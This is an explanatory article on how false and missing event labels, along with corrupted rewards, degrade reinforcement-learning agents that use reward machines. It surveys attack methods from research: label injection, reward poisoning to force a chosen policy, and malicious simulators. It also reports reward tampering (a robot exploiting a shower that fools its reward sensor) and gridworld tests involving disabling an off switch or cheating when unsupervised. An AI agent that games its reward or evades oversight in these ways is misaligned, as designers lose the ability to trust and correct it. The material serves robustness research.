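# Hallucinated and blinded observations in reinforcement learning: why false events and missing events harm an agent differently

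## How an agent perceives events and remembers its task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A trained agent depends on its sensors and the software that interprets them. These can report an event that never happened (hallucination) or miss a real one (blinding).

False events can harm an agent much more than missing events, even when its sensors err equally often. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Nodari (2023), compares the two kinds of error. In one test, agents in a small grid world had to press a button, then find and eat a cookie. Without errors, they always succeeded. When each report of events had a 50% chance of corruption, they failed in 54.82% of attempts if the corrupted reports could contain false events, and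 in 11.71% if the corruption could only delete true ones. The explanation depends on how this kind of agent keeps track of its task.

### Learning from reward

An agent interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At each step it receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the next observation. An episode is one attempt at the task, from an initial situation until the task ends or time runs out. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by adjusting that rule to increase the expected total reward. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) for each step of delay, so they aim to maximise the average of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over many episodes.

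An agent's policy changes in response to rewards during training, then stays fixed during deployment. Nodari corrupts only deployed agents and explicitly excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. The agents he studies therefore can't learn from their mistakes, so if a false report sends one to the wrong place, the same report will send it there again.

### Why the agent needs a memory

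In the easiest problems, each observation contains the complete state of the world, so the agent can choose well using only the current observation. Most real problems are partially observable, meaning the sensors capture only part of the state. Nodari gives the example of blackjack, where the order of the deck determines which cards come next, but the player sees only the cards already drawn. A policy based only on the current hand must make the same move whenever that hand turns up, even though earlier draws have changed the odds.

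*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler example, the cookie domain. Three rooms open off a hallway, and one of them has a button. Pressing it makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in. In the hallway, its observation is the same whether or not it has already pressed the button, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't both send it to the button before the press and send it to look for the cookie afterwards.

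The best action may depend on the entire history of observations and actions, which keeps growing, so the agent needs a way to compress it. One method that takes little computation is to give the policy the last few observations at once, but this helps only when the agent needs to remember a few steps back. Recurrent neural networks carry a learned summary forward from step to step, which lets them reach further back, but training them takes considerably more computation. A third method gives the agent a small, explicit record of how far the task has advanced. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that agents using such a record as memory clearly outperformed standard deep-learning agents with recurrent networks in the cookie domain and two similar ones.

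### Labels

The record does not work from raw observations. It works from named events, such as "button pressed" or "cookie in this room", and a detector has to supply them. That detector is the labelling function. The designer first fixes a finite set $P$ of events that matter for the task. At every step the labelling function takes the previous observation, the action and the new observation, and returns the events from $P$ that hold. The set it returns is the label for that step:

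$$L: O \times A \times O \to 2^P$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible observations, $A$ the set of actions, and $2^P$ the collection of all subsets of $P$, the empty one included. (At the very first step there is only one observation to go on, and the definition makes an allowance for that.)

Any event not listed in the label counts as false. The format has no entry for "could not tell", so a detector returns the same label whether it missed a button press or there was no press to detect.

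In a grid world, the labelling function is a few lines of code with full access to the simulation, and it makes no errors unless someone introduces them. Outside simulations, it is perception software. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection, which must decide from obstructed cameras and laser sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is. Nodari imagines an image-recognition network running as a separate program, perhaps on a server that sends the detected events to the agent. Most earlier methods for learning task records from experience nonetheless assume that the labelling function is flawless, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) calls a key limitation.

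### Reward machines

The explicit record is a reward machine, a device that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Its original purpose had little to do with memory. Programmers normally hand a learning algorithm a reward function as a black box, and the reward machine was a way of writing that function down so that the algorithm could exploit its structure. In the later standard definition by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, it has five parts:

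- a finite set $U$ of machine states;
- an initial state $u_0$, where every episode starts;
- a set $F$ of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which takes the current machine state and the current label and returns the next machine state;
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which in the simple version used here takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

The running example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the robot reaches the coffee. Arriving at the office in $u_1$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. The reward for arriving at the office is therefore 1 or 0 depending on whether the robot reached the coffee first, so it can't be a function of the robot's position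 alone.

With the machine in place, one time step runs as follows.

1. The agent carries out action $a_t$ and receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$.
2. The labelling function produces the label $\sigma_t = L(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.
3. The machine moves to its next state, $u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t)$. In training it also issues the reward $r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t)$.
4. The policy chooses the next action from the observation $o_{t+1}$ and the machine state $u_{t+1}$ together.

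Unless the designer adds another memory, the machine state is the only record of the past that the policy receives. Nodari calls the machine a "storage medium" and says the information in it comes from the labelling function.

How much the machine remembers depends on its design. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw three machines for the cookie domain that pay exactly the same rewards. The crudest gets every reward right and is useless as memory. The most detailed has four states, which stand for no cookie, a cookie in one of two rooms, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. They call a machine like this last one perfect, meaning that once the current observation, machine state and action are given, the rest of the history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next:

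$$\Pr(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \Pr(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid u_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the full history of observations and actions, up to and including $o_t$ and $a_t$.

According to a theorem that Nodari cites from the 2019 version of the paper, if the machine is perfect, the best policy that reads only the observation and the machine state is also the best policy for the whole problem. But a machine is perfect only with respect to a particular labelling function. If the labels are corrupted, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the machine and the policy have not changed.

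### Simple Cookie World

Nodari illustrates this with Simple Cookie World, a simplified version of the cookie domain. It has a hallway and two rooms, with a button in the room to the right. Pressing the button always makes a cookie appear in the room to the left. The agent starts in the hallway. It receives a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and −0.1 for each earlier step, except the step in which it presses the button. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only the room it is in.

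Two events matter here: B, for "button pressed", and C, for "cookie eaten". The machine has three states:

| Machine state | Meaning | What the agent should do | Event that moves the machine on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Nobody has pressed the button yet | Go right and press it | B |
| $u_1$ | A cookie is waiting in the left-hand room | Go left and eat it | C |
| $u_2$ | The agent has eaten the cookie | Nothing; the episode is over | None |

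In an undisturbed run, the agent walks right while the machine is in $u_0$ and presses the button. The label {B} immediately moves the machine to $u_1$, before the agent can see a cookie. The agent then walks left, and the label {C} ends the episode. While the agent crosses back over the hallway, its observations are the same whether or not there is a cookie, so it goes left only because the machine is in $u_1$.

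Nodari's agents learned their behaviour with a method from the 2018 paper, Q-learning with reward machines, or QRM. Ordinary Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, namely the discounted reward the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. The finished agent simply takes the action with the highest value. QRM keeps a separate set of estimates $\tilde{q}_u$ for each machine state $u$, so in effect each stage of the task gets a policy of its own. After a move from observation $o$ to $o'$, the algorithm nudges each set of estimates towards

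$$\tilde{q}_u(o, a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{q}_{u'}(o', a')$$

where $r$ and $u'$ are the reward and the next machine state that would have followed had the machine been in $u$. Since the rules of the machine are known, the algorithm can work these out for every $u$ and not just the one the agent was actually in. A coffee robot that stumbles on the office empty-handed can thus still learn the way to the office. (The borrowing is less safe under partial observability, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, because a step that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another.)

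In deployment, the agent uses the current machine state to choose a set of estimates, then uses those estimates and the observation to choose an action. In Nodari's agents, each set is a separate neural network. If the machine state is wrong, the agent therefore switches to the wrong policy and carries it out as competently as usual.

### One false report, one lost report

Suppose the agent is still in the hallway and has not touched the button. The detector misfires once and returns {B}. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the policy for $u_1$ sends the agent left to get the cookie. But there is no cookie, and according to Nodari, the agent is now stuck going left forever in search of it.

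Even if every later label is correct, the agent can remain stuck in $u_1$. Only C leads out of that state, and C cannot occur without a cookie. The agent has to press the button to get a cookie, but the policy for $u_1$ gives it no reason to do so. Nodari's experiments cut every episode off after 500 steps, so a run like this would count as a failure.

Nodari uses "desynchronisation" for the underlying mismatch between the machine state and the real state of the task. The mismatch tends to last, because the machine computes each state from the one before. Li and colleagues likewise note that if an agent takes its labels at face value, one wrong machine state carries over into all the later ones. Their example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, its detector gives a 60% chance of gold.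 If the label includes "gold" whenever the chance is at least 50%, a robot that digs there will record that it has gold and set off for the depot with nothing of value.

In the opposite error, the agent presses the button and a cookie appears in the left-hand room, but the detector misses the press and returns an empty label. The machine stays in $u_0$. This is also desynchronisation, but here the machine lags behind the world. The agent keeps following the policy for $u_0$, which only directs it to go to the button and press it, so it presses again. If the detector reports the second press, the machine moves to $u_1$ and the agent goes left to a cookie that really is there.

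In a test in the larger, three-room Cookie World, Nodari hid the first unbroken run of "button pressed" reports from his agents and let all later ones through. None of the agents failed the task, and he inferred that they stepped away, came back and pressed the button a second time.

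## Corrupting what an agent sees and corrupting what it is rewarded for

In the button-and-cookie example, one false label sent a trained agent the wrong way for the rest of the episode. A false reward at the same moment would not have changed the agent's behavior, because its trained policy does not take the reward as an input.

An attacker can corrupt the rewards an agent uses only while it is learning, but can corrupt its observations and labels afterwards too, because the agent keeps using them. In his 2023 thesis, Nodari uses this difference to narrow down an attacker's possible targets, which are the reward machine's structure, its rewards, and the labels that move it from state to state. The designer fixes the structure before training starts, and the rewards matter only during training, so an attacker who can reach the agent only after deployment can attack only the labels.

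Training rewards shape an agent's policy, so they can affect how well it copes with bad labels after deployment. For example, reward shaping may make it more robust. But no one can corrupt these rewards once training is over.

### Agents that keep learning

Agents that keep learning after deployment, which Nodari left out, still use their rewards, so a false reward can still do damage. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) measured this damage in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*.

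The agents had to find a goal in 50 randomly generated grids of 20 × 20 cells. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the goal, and nothing else was rewarded. The agents used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. All rewards were correct for the first 1,000 episodes, which gave the agents time to learn a route. After that, whenever an agent reached a goal, an attacker flipped the sign of the reward with probability $p$, for example changing 1 to −1.

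With $p = 0.3$, performance collapsed within a few episodes, although the agents saw the grid correctly throughout. Agents that always took the action with the highest estimate lost their policy altogether. Some of those that occasionally acted at random partly recovered, but never to their earlier level. With $p$ above 0.4, all the learned policies were wrong.

### Random errors in training rewards

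Flipping three rewards in ten may sound bad enough to explain the collapse, but random errors need not change what an agent eventually learns. Suppose that instead of the true reward $r_t$ the agent receives $\tilde r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the error $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero whatever the agent has seen and whichever action it takes. The expected return of any policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varepsilon_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

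Every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy is still the best. (This is a standard calculation and does not come from Nodari's thesis, nor do the next two.)

Reward errors can change which behavior is best even when the average error is the same for every action. In Simple Cookie World, each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1. If a faulty sensor added 0.2 to every reward, each step would give +0.1 instead. Without discounting, an agent would then receive more total reward by wandering for 500 steps than by eating the cookie.

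Reward errors that average zero still slow learning. If two actions' true average rewards differ by 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent tries each action $n$ times, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The agent must try each action 800 times for the true gap to be twice that standard deviation. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 8 trials of each action would be enough.

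An agent can also correct for errors that do not average zero if it knows how often they occur. Wang, Liu and Li (2018) showed how in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. Suppose all rewards are 1 or −1 and 30% of each kind flip. The agent replaces every 1 it receives with 2.5 and every −1 with −2.5. A true reward of 1 then averages $0.7 \times 2.5 - 0.3 \times 2.5 = 1$. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with such corrected rewards converges to the optimal values.

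The correction again requires more data. If $e_+$ is the share of high rewards that flip to low and $e_-$ the share of low rewards that flip to high, the paper's upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/(1 - e_+ - e_-)^2$. When both rates are 30%, the bound is 6.25 times what it would be without errors. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

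By this reasoning, the agents of Majadas and colleagues should have coped. With flips at probability $p$, a goal reward of $r$ averages

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r$$

Only goals give a nonzero reward, so the flips shrink every policy's expected return by the same factor, and the best policy stays the best as long as $p$ is below 0.5. Majadas and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it means their result needs an explanation.

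The learning rate is probably the cause. In their experiments, each new reward replaces an eighth of the old estimate, however many rewards the agent has already received, so the errors never fully average out. If the true reward is 1 and $p$ is 0.3, the estimate for the last step into the goal hovers around 0.4. Three flipped rewards in a row then lower it to 0.23, 0.07 and −0.06. An agent that always follows its highest estimate will now choose almost any other action over entering the goal, so it never receives the correct rewards that would raise the estimate again. The convergence proof by Wang and colleagues requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, but these agents used a fixed one.

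Majadas and colleagues also attribute much of the harm to consecutive flips. In a second experiment, their agents began by acting entirely at random, then steadily reduced the share of random actions to zero over 5,000 episodes. These agents faced flipped rewards from the first episode, yet with $p$ below 0.3 they ended up taking only a few more steps than the best route required.

### Errors that repeat

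More data doesn't help an agent that gets the same false reward every time it visits the same place. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this case. Its example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading however often the robot returns.

Formally, they add a corruption function $C$ to the usual description of a task. In each state $s$ there is a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

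$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. Because the error depends on the state, an agent that maximises the rewards it receives will seek out states where the error raises them. Zero-mean noise creates no such incentive, because its average error is zero in every state.

Their main result is that no agent can reliably do well without some assumption about what the corruption can look like. They measure performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true rewards from the start. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy possible.

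The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes to compensate. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. But it misses in one world whatever true reward it gains in the other. The robot cannot find out by showering or baking whether the shower reading is false and baking cakes is really worthwhile, or the other way round.

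This is the worst case over all conceivable corruptions, and real sensors rarely fail that badly. But Everitt and colleagues also show that agents that reason about possible corruption can suffer nearly maximal regret even under much more favourable assumptions. They get better results by giving the agent other sources of information about the true reward, or by using random choice to make it optimise less strongly.

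Steering an agent toward a particular outcome is harder than just doing damage. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked when an attacker who alters training rewards can make an agent adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing. They studied linear decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are linear functions of features of the state and action. They count an attack as successful if the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

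They found an exact test, which looks for a false reward function that leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged but makes every alternative worse by some margin $\epsilon$ in every state the target policy reaches. The attack is possible if and only if the largest achievable $\epsilon$ is above zero. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agent strays from the target policy, which happens less and less often. In other tasks, the actions share features in such a way that the attacker can't make the alternatives look worse without changing rewards that have to stay the same.

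To try the test on less tidy problems, they learned approximate linear versions of three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run, and balancing a pendulum. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. They collected 100 environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust, and ran up to 20,000 training episodes in each. Depending on the task and the measure of success, attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88–95% of the robust ones.

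"Robust" here means only that the attacker can't impose one chosen policy with little corruption. It gives little information about whether false rewards could ruin the agent's performance. The same control task could also fall into either class, because the result for the linear version differed each time.

### When the labels determine the reward

In the cases discussed so far, the reward can be corrupted without changing the observations. When an agent trains with a reward machine, the two can't be corrupted separately, because the machine computes both its next state and the reward from the same label. A false label therefore corrupts both the agent's memory and its reward.

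In Simple Cookie World, if the machine is in $u_1$ and the detector wrongly reports {C}, "cookie eaten", the agent receives 1 instead of −0.1 and the episode ends as a success. If the detector misses a real {C}, the agent receives −0.1 instead of 1 and the machine stays in $u_1$. These reward errors are equal and opposite, but they don't cancel out, because a false {C} can occur anywhere, while a missed one can occur only where there is a cookie.

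A wrong label corrupts more estimates in Q-learning with reward machines, because the algorithm also uses each label to update estimates for states that the machine is not in. If the detector reports a false {C} before the agent has pressed the button, the machine stays in $u_0$, where C has no effect. But the algorithm also computes what would have happened in $u_1$, and records a reward of 1 there even though the agent ate nothing.

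A false {B}, "button pressed", has a subtler effect. Nodari's experiments don't cover this, but his definitions are enough to work out the direction of the error. Let $V_0(o')$ and $V_1(o')$ be the highest estimates at the next observation $o'$ in machine states $u_0$ and $u_1$. If each ordinary step in $u_0$ produces a false {B} with probability $f$, the algorithm pulls its estimate for that step towards an average of

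$$(1-f)\,\big[-0.1 + \gamma V_0(o')\big] + f\,\big[0 + \gamma V_1(o')\big]$$

The first part favours going right, towards the button. The second favours going left, because the estimates for $u_1$ are highest near the place where the cookie appears. So false reports affect some actions more than others, even if they are equally likely after every action. The argument that random noise doesn't change the best policy no longer applies, because it relies on the error averaging zero for each action.

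One solution is to make the reward independent of the labels. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for instance because a human supervisor checks. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise, so a false label can corrupt the agent's memory but not its reward. Label errors still matter a good deal in their setting, because the agent has to learn the reward machine from the labels, and errors lead it to learn the wrong one.

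Earlier results on the gold-mining task are similar. The robot earns its reward by delivering gold to the depot, and the episode ends if it arrives without gold. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that all the methods it compared performed almost optimally with a perfect detector. When the detector made errors, each of the two older methods did worse in at least one test.

### False observations and false warnings in training

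Nodari considers training hard to attack because companies usually do it behind layers of security, though he admits that this varies. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a malicious simulator can compromise an agent's training without altering or even observing its rewards.

False observations can also leave an agent with nothing useful to learn. An agent that knows about a predictable distortion can undo it, so the attacker in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) picks the distortion at random before training and keeps it fixed. In one version, the attacker shuffles the names of the states, so that an agent in state 1 might always observe state 3 during training.

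The main example has three states, three actions and two equally likely sets of rules for how actions move the agent between states. The attacker tosses a coin to decide which set the agent experiences in training, regardless of which is real. The agent therefore learns nothing about which set is real, even if it knows exactly how the attacker operates. The best it can do is compromise between the two optimal policies, which loses 44.3% of the value it could have had.

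They also prove a general lower bound of $\epsilon P_e$ on the expected regret. Here $P_e$ is the probability that even the best possible guess about the real rules is wrong, and $\epsilon$ is a loss that any policy other than the right one is sure to exceed. In the example, $P_e$ is one half.

The problem resembles that of the robot in the shower. The distortion varies randomly between training runs but stays fixed within each one, so longer training only reinforces what the agent has wrongly learned. The harm also depends on the distortion ending with training. If the state names stayed shuffled after deployment, the policy would still fit what the agent observes.

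Language-model agents can learn from experience without any change to the model by writing rules for themselves. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how false alarms affect this kind of learning. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned its way through small grid worlds, each with a hidden danger. In each of three rounds, it played three episodes, received a list of the steps that had set off a warning, and revised its rules.

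These warnings fall between the two channels. Each one reports an event, as a label does, but the model uses it only to improve its later behaviour, as it would a reward. Gallego added false warnings to up to 50% of the harmless steps and told the model that warnings might occasionally be wrong, but not how often.

At the 50% rate, performance on the hidden safety measure fell by 15% on average over five grid worlds. The average hides a wide spread:

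| Grid world | What the agent had to avoid | Loss at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Disabling a device that can interrupt it | 0% |
| Whisky & Gold | An item that makes its later actions random | 0% |
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 19% |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 59% |

In the fifth, Boat Race, the model did badly when only 5% of harmless steps set off a warning, but recovered when the false-alarm rate was higher. Gallego suggests that the model takes each false alarm seriously when there are few, and looks for patterns when there are many. With only three runs per setting, the result could also be due to chance.

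Gallego credits the overall robustness to comparison between episodes, since real dangers trigger a warning every time and false alarms don't. One rule the model wrote treats an action as dangerous only if it drew a warning at the same position in at least two episodes. This works well when false alarms are rare. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a harmless step repeated in all three episodes has a 2.8% chance of drawing two or more warnings. At a 50% rate, the chance rises to 50%, so the rule can't explain why two of the grid worlds showed no loss. (The probabilities of repeated warnings are not Gallego's.) His other explanation fits better: in those two worlds, the dangerous step is pressing a button or picking up an item, which stands out from ordinary movement.

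Gallego only ever added false warnings. He did not test what happens when the monitor misses a real danger.

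## What counts as a hallucinated observation and what counts as a blinded one

Nodari formally defines both false events and missing events. He imagines an attacker who intercepts each label between the detector and the agent and forwards a different one, but the definitions apply equally well to a faulty sensor.

A hallucination attack is any function

$$\tau_H: \mathbb{N} \times 2^P \to 2^P$$

It takes the number of the time step and the true label $\sigma$, and returns the label that reaches the agent. The result can be any set of events from $P$. A blinding attack $\tau_B$ is a function of the same form with one restriction:

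$$\tau_B(t, \sigma) \subseteq \sigma \quad \text{for every time step } t \text{ and every label } \sigma$$

It can delete some or all of the true events, but it can't add any.

The three-room Cookie World shows how much this restriction rules out. Nodari's version has eight events. Events 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the agent's current room (1 is the hallway), and every true label contains one of them. Events b and c mean that the agent is in the same room as the button or the cookie, and B and C mean that it has pressed the button or eaten the cookie. When the agent is in room 2 with the cookie, the true label is {2, c}. A hallucination attack can return any of the $2^8 = 256$ possible labels, but a blinding attack can return only {2, c}, {2}, {c} or the empty label.

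### Blinding as a special case of hallucination

Every blinding attack is also a hallucination attack, because a function that returns a subset of $\sigma$ still returns a set of events. The reverse doesn't hold. A function that reports {B} at every step is a hallucination attack, but not a blinding attack, since it reports a button press even when there was none. Nodari therefore writes the set of blinding attacks as a proper subset of the set of hallucination attacks:

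$$T_B \subset T_H$$

Blinding attacks are a subset of hallucination attacks, so the worst possible hallucination attack does at least as much harm as the worst possible blinding attack. But this doesn't determine which kind of random noise does more harm on average, because random noise rarely picks the worst possible label. Many false events trigger no transition in the reward machine and might have no effect at all. Nodari therefore had to run both kinds of noise to compare their average harm.

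Nodari also had practical reasons for treating blinding separately. An attacker who injects false events needs to know which events would move the machine out of its current state, and when to inject them. An injected event that triggers nothing may still help the victim detect the attack. The attacker also has to find the transition that would do the most damage. If the machine contains a loop, there may be infinitely many paths to compare. An attacker who only deletes events has far fewer options and can rank them with simple rules. Nodari therefore developed several targeted blinding attacks but tested hallucination only as random noise.

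### How the random noise works

Random blinding noise corrupts each label with a probability equal to the noise level. Corruption replaces the label with one of its strict subsets (any subset except the whole label), chosen at random. A label with $k$ events has $2^k - 1$ strict subsets. An empty label has none, but this case never comes up in Nodari's test worlds because every label contains a room.

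Nodari gives pseudocode for this procedure but not for random hallucination noise. His definition would allow anything from one extra event to a completely new label, and these could have very different effects.

A companion paper probably fills the gap. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents in Cookie World and in Symbol World, where the agent has to read an instruction and collect the right symbol. Their noise corrupts a label as follows:

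1. Pick one event at random from the true label.
2. Pick one event at random from the full set $P$.
3. If the two are the same, delete that event from the label. Otherwise, replace the first with the second.

Their results match the thesis's results for hallucination noise at all seven noise levels in both worlds. At 50% noise in Cookie World, for example, their success rate is 45.18% and the thesis's failure rate is 54.82%, which sum to 100%. The two works almost certainly describe the same runs.

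If so, Nodari's hallucination noise was much milder than his definition allows. It always removed exactly one true event and inserted at most one false one, so it never added a false event to an otherwise intact label. The companion paper leaves out the third test world, Keys World, so the procedure there is less certain. Labels in Keys World can also list the same event twice, when two keys are in one room, and neither work explains how the noise handles duplicates.

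The details matter for the comparison, because at the same noise level the two procedures do not remove the same amount of true information. The table shows what happens on average to the label {2, c} once the noise has struck, assuming that every random choice is uniform. (The figures follow from the two procedures, but neither work gives them.)

| Effect on {2, c} | Blinding noise | Hallucination noise |
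|---|---|---|
| True events lost | 1.33 | 1 |
| Chance of losing c | 67% | 50% |
| Chance of gaining a false event | 0% | 75% |

For a label with only one event, such as {1} in the hallway, both procedures always remove that event. Blinding noise therefore removes at least as many true events on average as hallucination noise, whatever the label. If hallucination noise still causes more failures, the false events it inserts are probably the cause.

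Noise levels from different studies are not directly comparable. In his bachelor's thesis, *Reward Machines: Effects of Noisy Labelling Functions in Complex Grid Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, Erdelez (2024) used the noise level as the probability of replacing a detected event with one drawn at random from all possible events. The draw can return the original event, so with the eight events in his office world, a noise level of 40% changes only 35% of non-empty labels. Empty labels are never changed, so the agent may mistake a coffee machine for a pile of mail but won't detect coffee in an empty corridor.

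### What remains after a deletion

The label {2, c} has three strict subsets, and they can affect the agent in quite different ways:

| Corrupted label | What the noise removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The room and the cookie | Silence |
| {c} | The room | A partial truth: there is a cookie here, but the label doesn't show where "here" is |
| {2} | The cookie | A misleading remainder: the agent is in room 2, and there is no cookie |

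If blinding noise removes c while the agent is in room 2 with the cookie, the remaining label {2} is misleading because it is also the normal label for room 2 without a cookie. In Cookie World, the cookie always appears in room 0 or room 2, so once the agent has pressed the button, the label {2} moves the machine to a state that means "the cookie is in room 0". The agent may then leave to search the wrong room.

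A blinding attack can't insert a false event, but it can still cause a false transition if the reward machine has a rule that depends on an event being absent. In Nodari's reward machine for Cookie World, deleting the event c stops the machine from recording that the cookie is in room 2 and also makes it record that the cookie is somewhere else. This is a counterexample to Nodari's claim that blinding can only prevent transitions, while hallucination can cause false ones.

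The other two corrupted labels are less dangerous because the machine has no rule for a label without a room, so it stays in its current state. An agent could also detect the fault, since every genuine label in Cookie World contains exactly one room. That check would not catch {2}, because it does too.

### Harder cases

Some errors are both false and missing events. Suppose the agent is in room 2 with the cookie, but the detector returns {0, c}. It has missed event 2 and invented event 0. Under Nodari's definitions this is hallucination and not blinding, because the result is not a subset of {2, c}. To describe the error fully, one has to compare the true label $\sigma$ with the reported label $\sigma'$ in both directions:

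$$\text{false events} = \sigma' \setminus \sigma, \qquad \text{missing events} = \sigma \setminus \sigma'$$

Blinding adds no false events. In the example, one false event replaces one real event. Most corruptions in Nodari and Cerutti's procedure are swaps like this, so the results for hallucination noise include the harm from lost events as well as invented ones.

Replayed data can also be false, even if it was correct when the sensor recorded it. If the agent leaves room 2 for the hallway, the true label changes from {2, c} to {1}. A stuck detector that sends {2, c} again hallucinates two events. If the agent had stayed in room 2, the replay would have changed nothing.

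Strictly speaking, a replay falls outside Nodari's definition, because its output depends on an earlier label as well as the current label and time step. Random noise doesn't quite fit either, since the same label at the same step can produce different results. But the test still works for one corrupted label at a time. If the reported label is a subset of the true one, it is blinded, or correct if the two are equal. If it contains anything that the true label doesn't, it is hallucinated.

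Whether the agent knows that information is missing also matters. Information theory has a standard model for each case. In a binary erasure channel, the receiver gets either the correct bit or a mark showing that the bit was lost. In a Z-channel, every 0 arrives correctly, but a 1 sometimes arrives as a 0, and the receiver can't tell it from a real 0. Blinding noise affects each event the way a Z-channel affects a bit, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", so every event in the label is real, but an event missing from the label may still have happened.

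Silent losses destroy more information than flagged ones. An erasure channel that loses half of all bits can carry at most 0.5 bits of information per bit sent. A Z-channel that turns half of the 1s into 0s can carry at most 0.32, even though it never changes a 0.

A designer could flag outages for a reward machine by adding an event such as "detector offline" to $P$, though Nodari doesn't do this. When the detector is offline, that event is true, so a label containing only that event is still a subset of the true label. The outage therefore still counts as blinding, but the machine can now have a rule for it, and the policy can learn to wait or look again.

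A blank camera image is harder to classify because Nodari's definitions apply to labels, and an image is an observation. The classification depends on the label the detector returns. If the detector returns an empty label for a black image, the result is blinding, but if it wrongly detects a closed door, one of the events in Keys World, the result is hallucination.

A blank image would also affect the policy directly, since the policy takes both the observation and the machine state as input. Nodari's noise corrupts only the labels, so his agents always saw the room they were in correctly, even when the label was for a different room.

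Without labels, there is no set of true events to compare observations with. In *Geometry of Uncertainty*, Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026) estimate the state of the world from several noisy sensors without knowing in advance how noisy each one is. With such a system, one would have to judge a blank image by how far it moves the estimate from the truth.

### False positives and false negatives

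A false event is a false positive, and a missing event is a false negative. Parac and colleagues describe the detector for each event by how well it avoids these two errors. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports the event when the event is present. Its specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the event is absent. With $l$ for the event and $\tilde l$ for the report:

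$$\text{sensitivity} = \Pr(\tilde l = 1 \mid l = 1), \qquad \text{specificity} = \Pr(\tilde l = 0 \mid l = 0)$$

Blinding noise lowers sensitivity and leaves specificity at 100%. Noise that only added events would do the reverse, and swaps lower both.

One noise level can correspond to quite different values of each. When the true label is {2, c} and the noise level is 50%, the two procedures give the following (again, the figures are not from either work):

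| | Blinding noise | Hallucination noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for c | 67% | 75% |
| Specificity for each absent event | 100% | 93.75% |

Hallucination noise misses the cookie less often, and it reports any particular absent event only one time in 16. But six events are absent from {2, c}, so 37.5% of the labels the agent receives there contain a false event.

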